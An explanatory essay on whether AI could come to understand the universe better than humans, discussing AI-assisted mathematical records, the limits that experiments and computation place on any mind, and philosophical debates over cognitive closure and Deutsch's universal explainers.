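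AI is also making more work checkable. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in September a swarm of Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into about 13 million lines of code that a computer could check. By November the company needed only 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math did the same for the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which fills tens of thousands of pages and which no human had fully understood. Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

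If AI is trained on problems whose solutions computers can check, it should get better at long and abstract mathematics. It is less clear how much this will help in other fields. A proof-checker can confirm that a physicist's conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not whether the assumptions are true.

### Elliptic curves and a technique from 2006

Even a success that anyone can check may not contain a new idea. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + 17. Mathematicians look for its rational points, where x and y are both whole numbers or fractions. This curve has rational points at (−2, 3) and (−1, 4), and the line through them meets the curve at another, (4, 9), since 81 = 64 + 17. Repeating such steps produces all the other rational points from a few starting points. The rank is roughly the number of independent starting points a curve needs, which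 is 2 for this curve.

High ranks are extremely rare. In 2006 Noam Elkies of Harvard found a curve of rank at least 28, and the record stood until 2024, when he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29. Both records came from the same method, according to the Simons Collaboration's *Record breaking elliptic curve!* (2024). Elkies started with a geometric object called a K3 surface, which he could slice into infinitely many elliptic curves, nearly all with at least 17 independent points. He then looked for a slice with as many extra independent points as possible, and the 2024 curve had 12.

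Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank* set rank 30 as a challenge for AI. Because such curves are so hard to construct, Epoch AI hoped that an AI would need "a useful new idea" to solve it. On 20 August 2026, Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell posted a curve of rank at least 30 that they had found with Claude, and three days later they posted one of rank at least 31. Their prompt was fairly simple, according to Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*, though both knew the field well. Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li have since found a curve of rank at least 32.

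These records apparently didn't require the new idea. Quanta Magazine reported in November that the AI-assisted searches behind them relied on the technique from 2006, and it took the race as a sign of AI's current limits. People may also have found a rank-30 curve before Claude did. *Elliptic curve rank growth in multi-quadratic extensions* (2026) credits Elkies and Klagsbrun with one and dates it to 2025, though Claude's was published first.

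Claude may still have contributed something of its own. According to *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell-Weil rank 17, I* (2026), every known curve of rank above 24 came from Elkies's one surface "before the AI explosion of the summer of 2026". If some of the later curves come from other surfaces, a person or a model had the real but modest idea of using the old technique on new surfaces.

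Mathematicians most want to know whether ranks have a limit. According to Quanta Magazine, most experts used to think that they didn't, but more recent evidence suggests that they do. A curve of rank 32 is consistent with either answer, because a limit could be 32 or 3,000. The record rose by three in three months without bringing mathematicians noticeably closer to an answer.

Some records do come with new ideas. Multiplying two square tables of numbers by the school method takes eight times as much work when the tables are twice as wide. For very large tables, the best method known before October 2026 reduced that to about 5.2 times, and a proof by OpenAI reduced it to about 4.8. Bauschard reports that mathematicians have since written up the argument and extended it to number systems that the original did not cover. People can't extend a lucky find this way, so the mathematicians' success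 suggests that the proof contained an idea as well as a better number. It will also be useful to see whether people can extend the equation behind the local smoothing proof.

### Ahead in one subject and behind in another

Even if one ability explains all the wins, it may not be enough for understanding the universe. People set every problem in the table above. Sogge's conjecture was valuable because so many other results follow from it, and recognizing a statement like that before anyone has proved it takes understanding. AI's successes so far are mostly answers to questions people already knew were important, so they don't show whether AI can find the next such question.

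Beating humans in some fields therefore doesn't prove that an AI has deeper understanding overall. Its failures in other fields don't rule out deeper understanding where it does well, either. An AI that designs useless tests and misjudges philosophical arguments could still understand the focusing of waves better than any living mathematician. Human understanding is uneven too. Newton explained the motions of the planets but also spent decades on alchemy without comparable success.

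Anyone who claims that AI understands the universe better than people has to compare them in each subject and decide how much each one counts. If AI were far ahead in mathematics, slightly ahead in physics and behind in the study of human societies, the answer would depend on whether one takes understanding the universe to mean mainly understanding particles and fields, or understanding people as well.

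## What understanding the universe needs besides intelligence

Physics, biology and cosmology are about one particular universe, so even a mind that reasoned perfectly would have to observe it. It would need fewer observations if it could learn more from each one. AI's clearest successes in 2026 were in mathematics, which requires no outside evidence. A mathematician can prove a theorem about waves without looking at water, but someone has to look at water to find out whether real waves meet the theorem's assumptions.

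### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could learn an enormous amount from very little data. His short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. Stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, one star each second. After seven weeks, the 4,194,304 changes form a grid of data, and scientists have ten years to study it before the next grid arrives. By the fifth grid, they can predict almost exactly what they will see.

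Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would have general relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still rank Newton's mechanics higher. General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity, in which mass curves space and time, and falling bodies follow the curves.

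The amount that can be learned from data is limited in theory, but the limit is very high. One bit, a single yes or no, can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. Twenty bits can therefore pick out one possibility in a million. Three frames from a basic webcam, with 640 × 480 pixels and 24 bits per pixel, come to about 22 million bits before compression. The equations of general relativity would probably fit into a few thousand. Yudkowsky's standard of perfect efficiency is Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every theory a computer could run, gives more weight to shorter ones, and updates the weights on the data.

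In 2023 titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, replied that almost none of those bits have anything to do with gravity. Suppose two apples of 0.1 kg each are half a metre apart. By Newton's law, they attract each other with a force of

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r² = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

Dividing the force by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second per second. After ten seconds, each apple has moved 1.3 nanometres, roughly the width of ten atoms. If a webcam pixel covers half a millimetre, it is nearly 400,000 times as wide as that movement. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple about seven billion times as hard as the other apple's gravity pulls on it. In empty space, the apples would take about 30 hours to meet. (titotal forgot to divide by the mass and so gives five days and a shorter distance, but the conclusion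 is the same.)

A video of two apples falling side by side therefore shows no attraction between them, which looks like evidence against Newton's claim that all masses attract. To keep the claim, the AI would have to suppose an unseen body off screen, some 10²⁵ times as heavy as an apple, with its centre millions of metres away. titotal lists simpler explanations, such as that the ground might exert a constant force on everything, or that the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. The pictures in titotal's post are another example, because the apple and the grass were made with computer graphics that used neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

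Telling Newton from Einstein is harder still. Near the Earth's surface, their predictions differ by about one part in a billion. An apple falls about two centimetres in three ordinary video frames, so the two predictions for that fall differ by less than the width of an atom. Physicists got their evidence from specially built equipment and from the sky. In 1798, Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls, using weights of about 160 kg and a delicate balance that he shielded from draughts. Astronomers needed generations of telescope records to show that Mercury's orbit turns 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) more per century than Newton's law predicts. In 1919, they used an eclipse to measure how far the Sun bends starlight.

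titotal is right about the evidence but attacks a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made. He said that the AI would consider general relativity, and titotal takes this to mean that it would think the theory fairly likely. One of titotal's rival explanations even helps Yudkowsky. Einstein started towards general relativity in 1907 when he realized that a person in a closed room can't tell gravity from acceleration, which is the spaceship idea. But he also needed to know that light has the same speed for every observer, and he got that from a century of experiments on electricity and light.

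### When rival theories fit the same data

More thinking can't make up for missing evidence when two theories predict the same observations. In probability theory, new data change the odds between theories A and B as follows:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the data if A is true / probability of the data if B is true)

If both theories make the apple video equally probable, the fraction is 1, and the odds stay the same no matter how many frames the video has. Philosophers call this underdetermination, and it also happens in Yudkowsky's story. After years of work on the first grid, his geniuses still have two leading theories. One is that the grid shows objects in five-dimensional space, and the other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, an array of cells that change by a fixed rule. The first 128 bits of the second grid are enough to decide between them.

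A defender of Yudkowsky could answer that the old odds matter as well. A mind used to curved geometry might find Einstein's equations no more complicated than Newton's and so take them seriously from the start, which would justify what Yudkowsky wrote. But the same mind would also have to take a huge number of other theories seriously, and it couldn't safely build anything that depended on which one was true.

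Physicists don't yet know whether the neutrino, a very light particle that hardly interacts with anything, is its own antiparticle. An electron can't be, because its antiparticle has the opposite charge, but a neutrino has no charge, and the measurements so far fit either answer. The best way to decide is to watch atoms such as xenon-136, which can decay by giving off two electrons and two antineutrinos. If neutrinos are their own antiparticles, a few of these atoms should give off only the two electrons.

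Searches have shown that such decays must be extremely rare, with a half-life of at least about 10²⁶ years. If the half-life is 10²⁸ years, a tonne of xenon-136 will produce one about every three years. A superintelligence could design a larger detector with less background noise, but it would still have to wait for the decays to happen.

In other cases, no measurement can decide between two theories, and scientists have to choose by reasoning. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, and found no sign of it. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects shrink in their direction of travel, which would hide the effect. The Earth would be about six centimetres shorter. In 1905 Einstein's special relativity explained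 the same result without an ether. Lorentz's finished theory, in which moving clocks also slow down, predicts the same measurements as Einstein's. Physicists preferred Einstein's because it assumed less, and it led him to general relativity. A more intelligent mind might have arrived at special relativity in 1887.

### How long experiments take

Intelligence can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed to find the right theory. If there are 1,000 possible theories and each experiment rules out half of those left, ten experiments are enough, while testing one theory at a time could take 999. Shortening the experiments themselves is much harder.

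Particle physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and found it in 2012. Much of that time went into building machines. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and circulated its first beams in 2008. Only about one collision in a billion produces a Higgs boson, so physicists also had to run the collider long enough to collect them. AI could improve the design and pick out interesting collisions faster, but people or robots would still have to dig the tunnel and make the magnets.

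Astronomers can't experiment on stars, so they often have to wait for something to happen. In February 1987 a star exploded in a neighbouring galaxy, and detectors on Earth caught about two dozen of its neutrinos. Physicists have studied them ever since. They would learn far more from an explosion inside our own galaxy, but those happen only once or twice in a typical century.

Testing an idea can take much longer than coming up with it, as it did with Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine. Moderna settled the design in two days in January 2020, but the first results showing that the vaccine worked came in November, after 95 of about 30,000 volunteers had caught the disease. A superintelligence could have saved at most two days on the design. It might have saved more by organizing the trial better, but enough volunteers would still have had to be exposed to the virus to show whether the vaccine worked.

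Trials of drugs for slower diseases take longer. Suppose 2% of the people at risk have a heart attack each year, and a new drug prevents one in five of these attacks. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 850 heart attacks to detect this effect reliably. Observing that many takes about 47,000 person-years, for example 10,000 people followed for nearly five years. A company could instead enrol 47,000 people for one year, but it wouldn't learn the effects of taking the drug for five years.

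Simulations can replace some experiments. AlphaFold has saved biologists much laboratory work, but only because people had already measured the structures it learned from. To simulate the effects of a drug on a whole body, an AI would first need equally good data on bodies.

Some facts also can't be deduced from any law, because they could have been different. The standard model of particle physics contains about twenty numbers, such as the masses of particles, that physicists have had to measure. A deeper theory might one day explain them, but most facts in biology can't be derived from a deeper theory. Nobody could deduce from physics that an asteroid would hit the Earth 66 million years ago and that mammals would take over from the dinosaurs. A superintelligence could get furthest by thought alone in physics, where the laws seem to be short and have many consequences.

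### Training a model on the knowledge of 1911

General relativity is a good test of what intelligence can add, because Einstein needed few new observations to find it. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis proposed testing whether a language model trained only on the knowledge of 1911 could find the theory, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张佳欣, 2026).

The model would know much more than a webcam could show it. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea about the closed room, Bernhard Riemann's geometry of curved spaces was more than fifty years old, and astronomers knew that Newton's theory didn't fully explain Mercury's orbit. The missing step was to treat gravity as curvature and find the right equations. Examiners could grade the answer easily, because the correct equations show Mercury's orbit turning by an extra 43 arcseconds a century and starlight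 that grazes the Sun bending by 1.75 arcseconds.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), one of Hassabis's own researchers, expects language models to fail at abduction, which means proposing a new explanation. He distinguishes it from deduction, which draws consequences from premises, and induction, which finds a pattern in many examples. He argues that Einstein had too few observations for induction and could not have deduced his premises, because deduction starts from premises. He concludes that Einstein used abduction, which Einstein described as a "jump" from experience to axioms.

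According to The Decoder, Zahavy concedes that language models can already choose the best explanation from a list of known ones, as a doctor does when diagnosing symptoms, and that one could probably derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. He doubts only that a model can invent a kind of explanation that nobody has put into words.

Zahavy wrote in January, before most of the year's mathematical results. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, whom 张佳欣 quotes, calls the refutation in May of Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture a real conceptual advance, because the AI introduced some small new abstractions. But he thinks the AI combined ideas already in the mathematical literature and did not make a leap like Einstein's.

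Models have mostly failed tests of this kind so far. An independent researcher trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900, then described to it experiments of the period and Einstein's thought experiment about a lift, a version of the closed room. When told about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses. This is close to Einstein's 1905 idea of light quanta, but the model couldn't develop it. It usually imitated the language of old physics books without grasping how the phenomena were related.

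These failures are weak evidence about the best AI, because there is so little old text to train on. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, collected 54 billion tokens for a model with a 1913 cut-off. *Introducing talkie* describes a larger model trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many as that larger model. A model trained on so little text might fail at physics because it never learned to reason well about anything.

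It is also difficult to keep later knowledge out of the training data. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) raise Hassabis's question and call models like theirs "contamination-free by construction". But 张佳欣 reports that their 1930 model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, because libraries had misdated some documents and scanning had mixed up others. A single modern preface to an old physics book could reveal the answer.

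If a model passed without leaks, Zahavy would be wrong about the jump, and there would be strong evidence that AI can find new premises as well as new proofs. The result would mean less if the examiners had given the model hints or picked the right theory from thousands of its guesses, so the model should have to choose its best answer before the examiners judge any. Even then, the examiners would have chosen the problem, and in 1911 few physicists other than Einstein thought that gravity was the one to work on.

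### A quantum theory of gravity

The answer to an unsolved problem can't be leaked. One such problem is how to combine general relativity, which treats gravity as the smooth curvature of spacetime, with quantum theory, which describes the other forces. Physicists have tried for about a century. On 25 November 2026, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a proposal that he had developed partly with GPT-6 Astra. Faisal (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory*, reports that the work took months and about 400 million tokens, and that Chandrasekaran works both at Stanford and on OpenAI's reasoning team.

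The usual way of applying quantum theory to gravity gives infinite answers at very small scales, which physicists can't remove as they can for other forces. 新智元's *GPT-6 Astra冲刺大一统理论，比黎曼猜想更震撼！奥特曼力转* (2026) explains that Chandrasekaran starts from small regions of spacetime called causal diamonds. Light spreading out from one event forms a cone, and all the light that could arrive at a later event forms another. The two cones meet and enclose a diamond. Chandrasekaran describes gravity by what happens on the surfaces of the cones, applies quantum theory there, and joins the diamonds along their edges to recover all of spacetime. He claims that this gives finite answers and yields the entropy of black holes, a measure of how many hidden states they have.

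Altman and Brockman shared the paper, and Brockman presented it as a step towards a deeper understanding of the universe. Physicists are divided. Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, calls Chandrasekaran a serious physicist but writes that the paper "doesn't even come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity". The paper starts with a classical theory and turns its quantities into quantum ones, an approach that stalled in the 1980s. The order in which position and momentum are multiplied matters in quantum theory but not in classical physics, so one classical theory can lead to several quantum theories, and there is no guarantee that any of them reproduces general relativity at large scales. In Oppenheim's view, the paper sidesteps a few of the old problems and assumes away or ignores the others. He isn't a neutral judge, since he has a rival theory in which gravity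 is not quantum, but the problems he lists are well known.

Even if Chandrasekaran could answer every objection, physicists would still not know whether the theory was true, because quantum effects should dominate gravity at energies nearly a million billion times those of the Large Hadron Collider. Reproducing the formula for black hole entropy, which Stephen Hawking and Jacob Bekenstein worked out in the 1970s, wouldn't confirm the theory either, because nobody has checked the formula against a real black hole. String theory and loop quantum gravity, two older approaches, also reproduce it in at least some cases, so doing so doesn't favour one theory over another. Some physicists hope to find out whether gravity is quantum at all by testing whether it can entangle two tiny objects in a laboratory. AI can now help produce candidate theories in months, so the shortage of experiments to test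 them will probably matter more than it used to.

### Limits on any mind

Other limits would apply even to a superintelligence that could do any experiment it wanted. Some are proven, and others are well supported but unproven.

| Limit | What it rules out | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Undecidability and incompleteness | A single method that answers every mathematical question | Mathematical proof |
| Chaos | Detailed long-range forecasts from imperfect measurements | Proof for some equations, and strong evidence from weather and orbits |
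| Cosmic horizon | Learning what most distant galaxies are like now | General relativity, if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating |
| Computational irreducibility | Shortcuts to what a complicated system will do | Proof for some computations, conjecture for most of nature |

In 1936 Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a tester existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the tester on its own code and then does the opposite of what the tester predicts, so the tester would be wrong about that program. Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 that if a list of axioms is consistent, strong enough for arithmetic, and can be written out by a computer, then some true statements cannot be proved from it.

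One consequence is that no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because that would require determining which programs ever produce an output. Undecidability also occurs in physics. Toby Cubitt and colleagues proved in 2015 that no algorithm can determine, for every idealized material, whether it has a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. But these theorems rule out only a single method that works in every case. A mind can still settle one question after another with new ideas or new axioms, so undecidability may rarely limit a superintelligence.

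In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. The astronomer Jacques Laskar found that an error in the Earth's position grows about tenfold every ten million years. An error of 15 metres today becomes 150 million kilometres, the Earth's distance from the Sun, after 100 million years. Measuring the position a thousand times as precisely would extend the forecast by only 30 million years. Detailed weather forecasts fail after about two weeks. Chaos limits prediction more than understanding, since a meteorologist can know exactly why next month's storms are unpredictable.

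The cosmic horizon comes from the expansion of the universe. If the expansion keeps accelerating as standard cosmology implies, light that leaves a galaxy today will never reach us from more than about 17 billion light years away. Around 95% of the galaxies in the observable universe are beyond that distance, and we see them only as they were long ago. This limit depends on whether dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps its strength. Some recent galaxy surveys have found hints that it is weakening.

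Computational irreducibility is the least certain of the four. A system is computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to learn what it will do than to apply its rules step by step. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram calls this a "hard limit" on what AI can do for science. Some systems have a shortcut. For a single planet orbiting a star, a formula gives its position a million years from now. Computer scientists have proved that some computations have no large shortcut, but for a hurricane or a living cell, the main evidence is that nobody has found one. Rough answers may be available where exact ones are not. For example, engineers can calculate the pressure of a gas without following individual molecules.

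### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A belief that rests on nobody having found a shortcut can turn out to be false, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) did in October 2026. ETH concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, where the task is to set each variable to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. A typical condition is "x or y or not z". With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Researchers had reduced the time from 2ⁿ to roughly 2^(0.39n). In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that such improvements have a limit, because for some constant c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

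*The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that many other results assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). For example, ETH implied that finding the largest group of mutual friends in a network takes exponential time. Those results have now lost their support, though some of their conclusions may still be true.

OpenAI's model found an algorithm whose running time is roughly

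2^(n × log log n / √(log n))

Instead of a constant c, n is now multiplied by a factor that shrinks extremely slowly towards zero as n grows. With constants ignored and logarithms taken to base 2, the factor is 0.97 for a million variables, 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ variables and 0.13 for 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate refutation that one of its Claude models discovered. Both algorithms can also count the solutions, and both companies checked their results in Lean.

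The new algorithm is no use in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so no computer could store such a puzzle.

People quickly learned and improved the proof, even though an AI had found it. The site that hosts Anthropic's paper labels it as mainly AI-generated text, of which humans understand "some parts". But within days of the announcements, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs that gave up some speed to make the argument clearer, and Fortnow recommends O'Donnell's to anyone who wants to understand the result. A month later, Cook (2026) reported an even simpler proof in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

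Turing's theorem is proven, so it can't be overturned the way ETH was, which was only a conjecture. Computational irreducibility in nature and the belief that P does not equal NP are also unproven, so they could still turn out to be false. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. It is still open because the new algorithm for 3-SAT is far too slow to count as quick. ETH was a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, so P ≠ NP can be true even though ETH is false.

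P versus NP also bears on how close a real machine could come to Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner. Suppose an AI is looking for a short, fast program that reproduces a set of measurements. Checking a proposed program is easy, since the AI only has to run it, but finding one may take an enormous search. If P equals NP and someone discovers a practical algorithm for such searches, AI could very quickly find the shortest such program for almost any data. When several equally short programs fit the data but predict different results for the next experiment, the AI would still have to do the experiment.

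## Whether AI could understand things that humans cannot

A superintelligence would have to wait for the same experimental results as people, but it might draw conclusions from them that no person could understand. Human minds might be unable to form the concepts an explanation needs, in which case more study or better teaching wouldn't help. Or people might be able to follow an explanation but lack the time, because it would take more than a lifetime to read or because new ones appeared faster than anyone could read them. In that case, people could look for a shorter explanation or divide the work.

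### A maze that rats can't learn

Suppose a maze has a long series of forks, and the way out is to turn right at every prime-numbered fork (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on) and left at the others. A rat might learn the first few turns by practice, but after that it would be guessing. More practice would presumably never teach it the rule, because a rat has no concept of a prime number.

People can solve a maze based on prime numbers, but rats can't. The linguist Noam Chomsky uses this example to suggest that there are also things people can't understand, since our brains evolved too. He calls questions that human minds are equipped to solve "problems" and those they aren't equipped to solve "mysteries", as the maze is for rats.

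Chomsky also argues from how children learn language. They learn to speak from fairly little evidence. He thinks they can do this only because they are born ready to consider certain kinds of grammar and no others, so there must be possible languages that they could never pick up in this way. Similarly, the genes that make a human embryo grow arms also prevent it from growing wings. If scientists find theories by considering a narrow range of ideas, a true theory outside that range may never occur to them.

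In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn used the term cognitive closure for a mind's inability to grasp a theory because its ways of forming concepts can't produce the ones the theory requires. His main example is how the brain produces consciousness. We can't find nerve cells through introspection or experiences by examining a brain. McGinn thinks some natural property connects the two, but that neither method can give us the concept of it. A different kind of mind might find the connection obvious.

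The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with animals because a rat can't ask what the rule of the maze is, whereas people can ask how the brain produces consciousness and can tell that some answers are wrong. This weakens McGinn's example but doesn't rule out closure, because there may be other questions that people can't ask, and nobody could give an example of one.

People understand quantum mechanics and curved space, which were of no use to their ancestors. That shows human minds can go far beyond what they evolved for. But any list of things people understand leaves out whatever they can't, so it's weak evidence that they can understand everything.

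AI could provide better evidence of cognitive closure, the idea that human minds are unable to understand some things. Suppose an AI had a theory of consciousness that correctly predicted which patients would remember something from an operation under anaesthetic. If other AIs could learn and extend the theory, but every human student still failed to understand it after decades of lessons, closure would be a good explanation, though so would bad teaching. No AI has yet produced a theory like this in any field.

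### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that people have no such blind spots. He calls them universal explainers, meaning that they can in principle understand anything that can be understood. *Book Review*, a summary of the book, describes his idea of a good explanation as one that "accounts for observations while being hard to vary". Ptolemy's circles fail this test because an astronomer could always adjust them to fit new observations.

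Deutsch's argument depends on four premises:

1. A universal computer can simulate any physical process, including the working of any mind, and a person with pencil and paper can follow any program.
2. Human language can express any explanation.
3. Notes and computers can give people as much memory as they need.
4. There is no known barrier between what can be explained and what can be explained to us.

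David Deutsch writes that "there can be only one type of person," a line quoted in *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, and he would count an AI that could create explanations as a person. If he is right, AI might understand things much sooner than humans do, but nothing that humans could never understand. DYEL's *Universal explainers* describes a weaker claim, that any human can in principle understand whatever any other human can. That could be true even if AI could understand things that no human could.

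The premise about computation has the best support. Turing based his abstract computer of 1936 on a human clerk working with pencil and paper, so a patient enough person can do whatever it does. Nobody has found a physical process that a universal computer couldn't simulate, given enough time and memory. According to Gervet's *David Deutsch's worldview*, Deutsch thinks this is also why the universe can be understood from inside.

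Universality is a threshold. A simple pocket calculator can't run a chess program, but any universal computer can, and adding chips only makes it faster. If people crossed a similar threshold and rats didn't, the rats' failure in the maze is no reason to expect another threshold above us.

The Romans needed new symbols to write ever larger numbers, but ten digits are enough to write any number. Language seems to have crossed a similar threshold, since people can build endless sentences from a limited vocabulary and invent words when they need them.

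Some understanding is hard to put into words. In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston lists several ways to think about a derivative, including as a speed, as the slope of a tangent line and as what a curve looks like under a powerful microscope. He warns that the differences between these start to disappear when people translate them into formal definitions. Mathematicians often convey such ideas with sketches and gestures, which work because people share much the same sense of space. An AI that could picture shapes in a thousand dimensions might have insights that would lose most of their content in any human language.

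Written notes are also less useful than memory, because a person has to bring them back to mind to use them and can attend to only a few things at once. People work around this limit by giving a complicated idea a name and treating it as a single thing. Thurston mentions "group" and "manifold", two terms that each replaced a long technical description. Nobody knows whether people can break up every explanation into ideas they can name and use this way.

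Deutsch defends the last premise by arguing that if we couldn't understand something even with the help of computers, we might as well call it supernatural. He told the science writer John Horgan in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch* that he sees "no insuperable impediments to the creation of knowledge other than laws of physics". But a rat can't understand the rule of the maze, and that rule isn't supernatural. Deutsch would answer that rats can't explain anything at all, so the disagreement again depends on whether there is only one threshold.

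### From running a program to understanding it

The weakest step in Deutsch's argument is the one from computation to understanding. A language model with 100 billion parameters does about 200 billion multiplications and additions for each token. You could in principle do them by hand, though at one a minute, without sleep, the first token would take about 380,000 years. You would still not understand what the model was explaining, just as Searle, in his Chinese room thought experiment, follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols without understanding Chinese.

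On Deutsch's view, however, if understanding is a kind of computation and the brain can carry out any computation, then a person could come to understand the theory directly, without having to run a program on paper.

That reply faces two difficulties. The brain has something like 100 trillion connections between its nerve cells, so some programs may be too big for it. If the person keeps the rest of a program on paper, they are again just following instructions.

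The other difficulty is getting the program into the brain. A games console contains a universal computer, but if the manufacturer has locked it, no series of button presses will make it run a spreadsheet. A rat's nerve cells could perhaps recognize prime numbers if someone rewired them, but no experience in a maze will rewire them that way. People are far easier to teach than rats, but whether teaching can get every possible explanation into a human brain is a question about how brains learn, which the theory of computation doesn't answer.

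Deutsch's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI can compute anything fundamentally new, but it doesn't prove that people can learn whatever AI learns. Chomsky and McGinn haven't shown that there is anything people can't learn, either.

### When length makes the difference

An AI with greater speed and memory could reach some explanations that humans cannot, even if Deutsch is right. In any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, some short statements have only enormously long proofs. If a formula could calculate, from the length of a provable statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof, a computer could find out whether any statement had a proof by checking every possible text up to that limit. Turing's work implies that no program can do this for every statement, so for any limit a formula can calculate, some provable statement has a shortest proof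 that exceeds it.

Some proofs may already be too long for a person to understand in practice. Thurston estimated that specialists can read a 15- or 20-page paper in a few hours or days. At 20 pages a day, one person would need 34 years to read the 250,000-page version of the proof that Alpöge found with Claude, while an AI might read it in days.

But the length of a text is a poor guide to how long it takes to explain. Thurston says that one specialist can often explain a new theorem to another in minutes, although the same proof takes an hour in a lecture and 15 or 20 pages in print. Much of the 250,000 pages may be detail that an expert could skip once someone had found the main idea.

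If the shortest explanation of some fact needed a million pages, nobody could read it in a lifetime at that speed. A team could divide it up, but perhaps no member would see how the whole fitted together. An AI with enough memory might see that, and so understand something that no individual human did. Deutsch could fairly say that this was only a difference in speed and memory, and that people might one day extend their own, but it would still limit what someone with an ordinary brain and eighty years to live could understand.

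### Scientists who read translations

In *Catching crumbs from the table*, a short story in Nature, Chiang (2000) imagines what would be left for human scientists to do if genetically altered people, whom he calls metahumans, surpassed them. The metahumans pass findings directly from brain to brain, and human journals print translations that puzzle even the most brilliant readers. No human has submitted original research for 25 years.

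Many human scientists have turned to interpreting metahuman work instead. Some decipher metahuman papers, and others take apart metahuman devices to find out how they work. A third group remotely studies a huge metahuman particle collider under the Gobi Desert, using a neutrino detector that metahumans built and humans don't understand.

The story is usually better read as being about people falling behind than about people being unable to understand. In it, experiments have recently confirmed one scholar's interpretation of metahuman genetics papers that were by then ten years old. Suppose that each year AI produced discoveries that took people ten years to understand. After a decade, people would have caught up with the AI's first year and would be 90 years of study behind. Their knowledge would keep growing, but it would be a shrinking share of everything that had been discovered.

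Chiang's narrator, a journal editor, defends the human scientists because metahumans may overlook what matters to humans. For example, it might not occur to metahumans to look for a treatment that would gradually raise an adult's mind to their level. They also seem to have little interest in teaching. The danger of overlooking human concerns may be smaller with AI, because people can ask it to work on such questions and to explain its answers. How well AI teaches will depend partly on whether companies train it to.

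### Fifty years with a proof nobody can check by hand

Mathematicians sometimes know that something is true without having a satisfying explanation of why. One example is the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer in 1976.

Suppose some maps need a fifth colour, and take one with as few countries as possible. Appel and Haken showed that it must contain at least one of a long list of small arrangements of countries. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) gives their number as 1,834. The computer checked that a map containing any of these arrangements can be coloured with four colours if all smaller maps can. All maps smaller than this one can be, so it would not need a fifth colour after all. This contradiction shows that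 no map needs a fifth colour.

People can understand this strategy, but the computer's checks are too long for anyone to go through by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematics had become partly experimental, since mathematicians now had to trust the result of running a machine. Others later cut the list to 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier used proof-checking software to verify the whole argument. People still cannot check any known proof without a computer.

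Thurston thought the controversy arose because mathematicians wanted to understand the theorem, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was true. He compared them to new computer users who print out the first 10,000 primes, only to find that the list isn't what they wanted. He measured mathematical progress by whether people came to think more clearly, and he saw proofs as a means to that.

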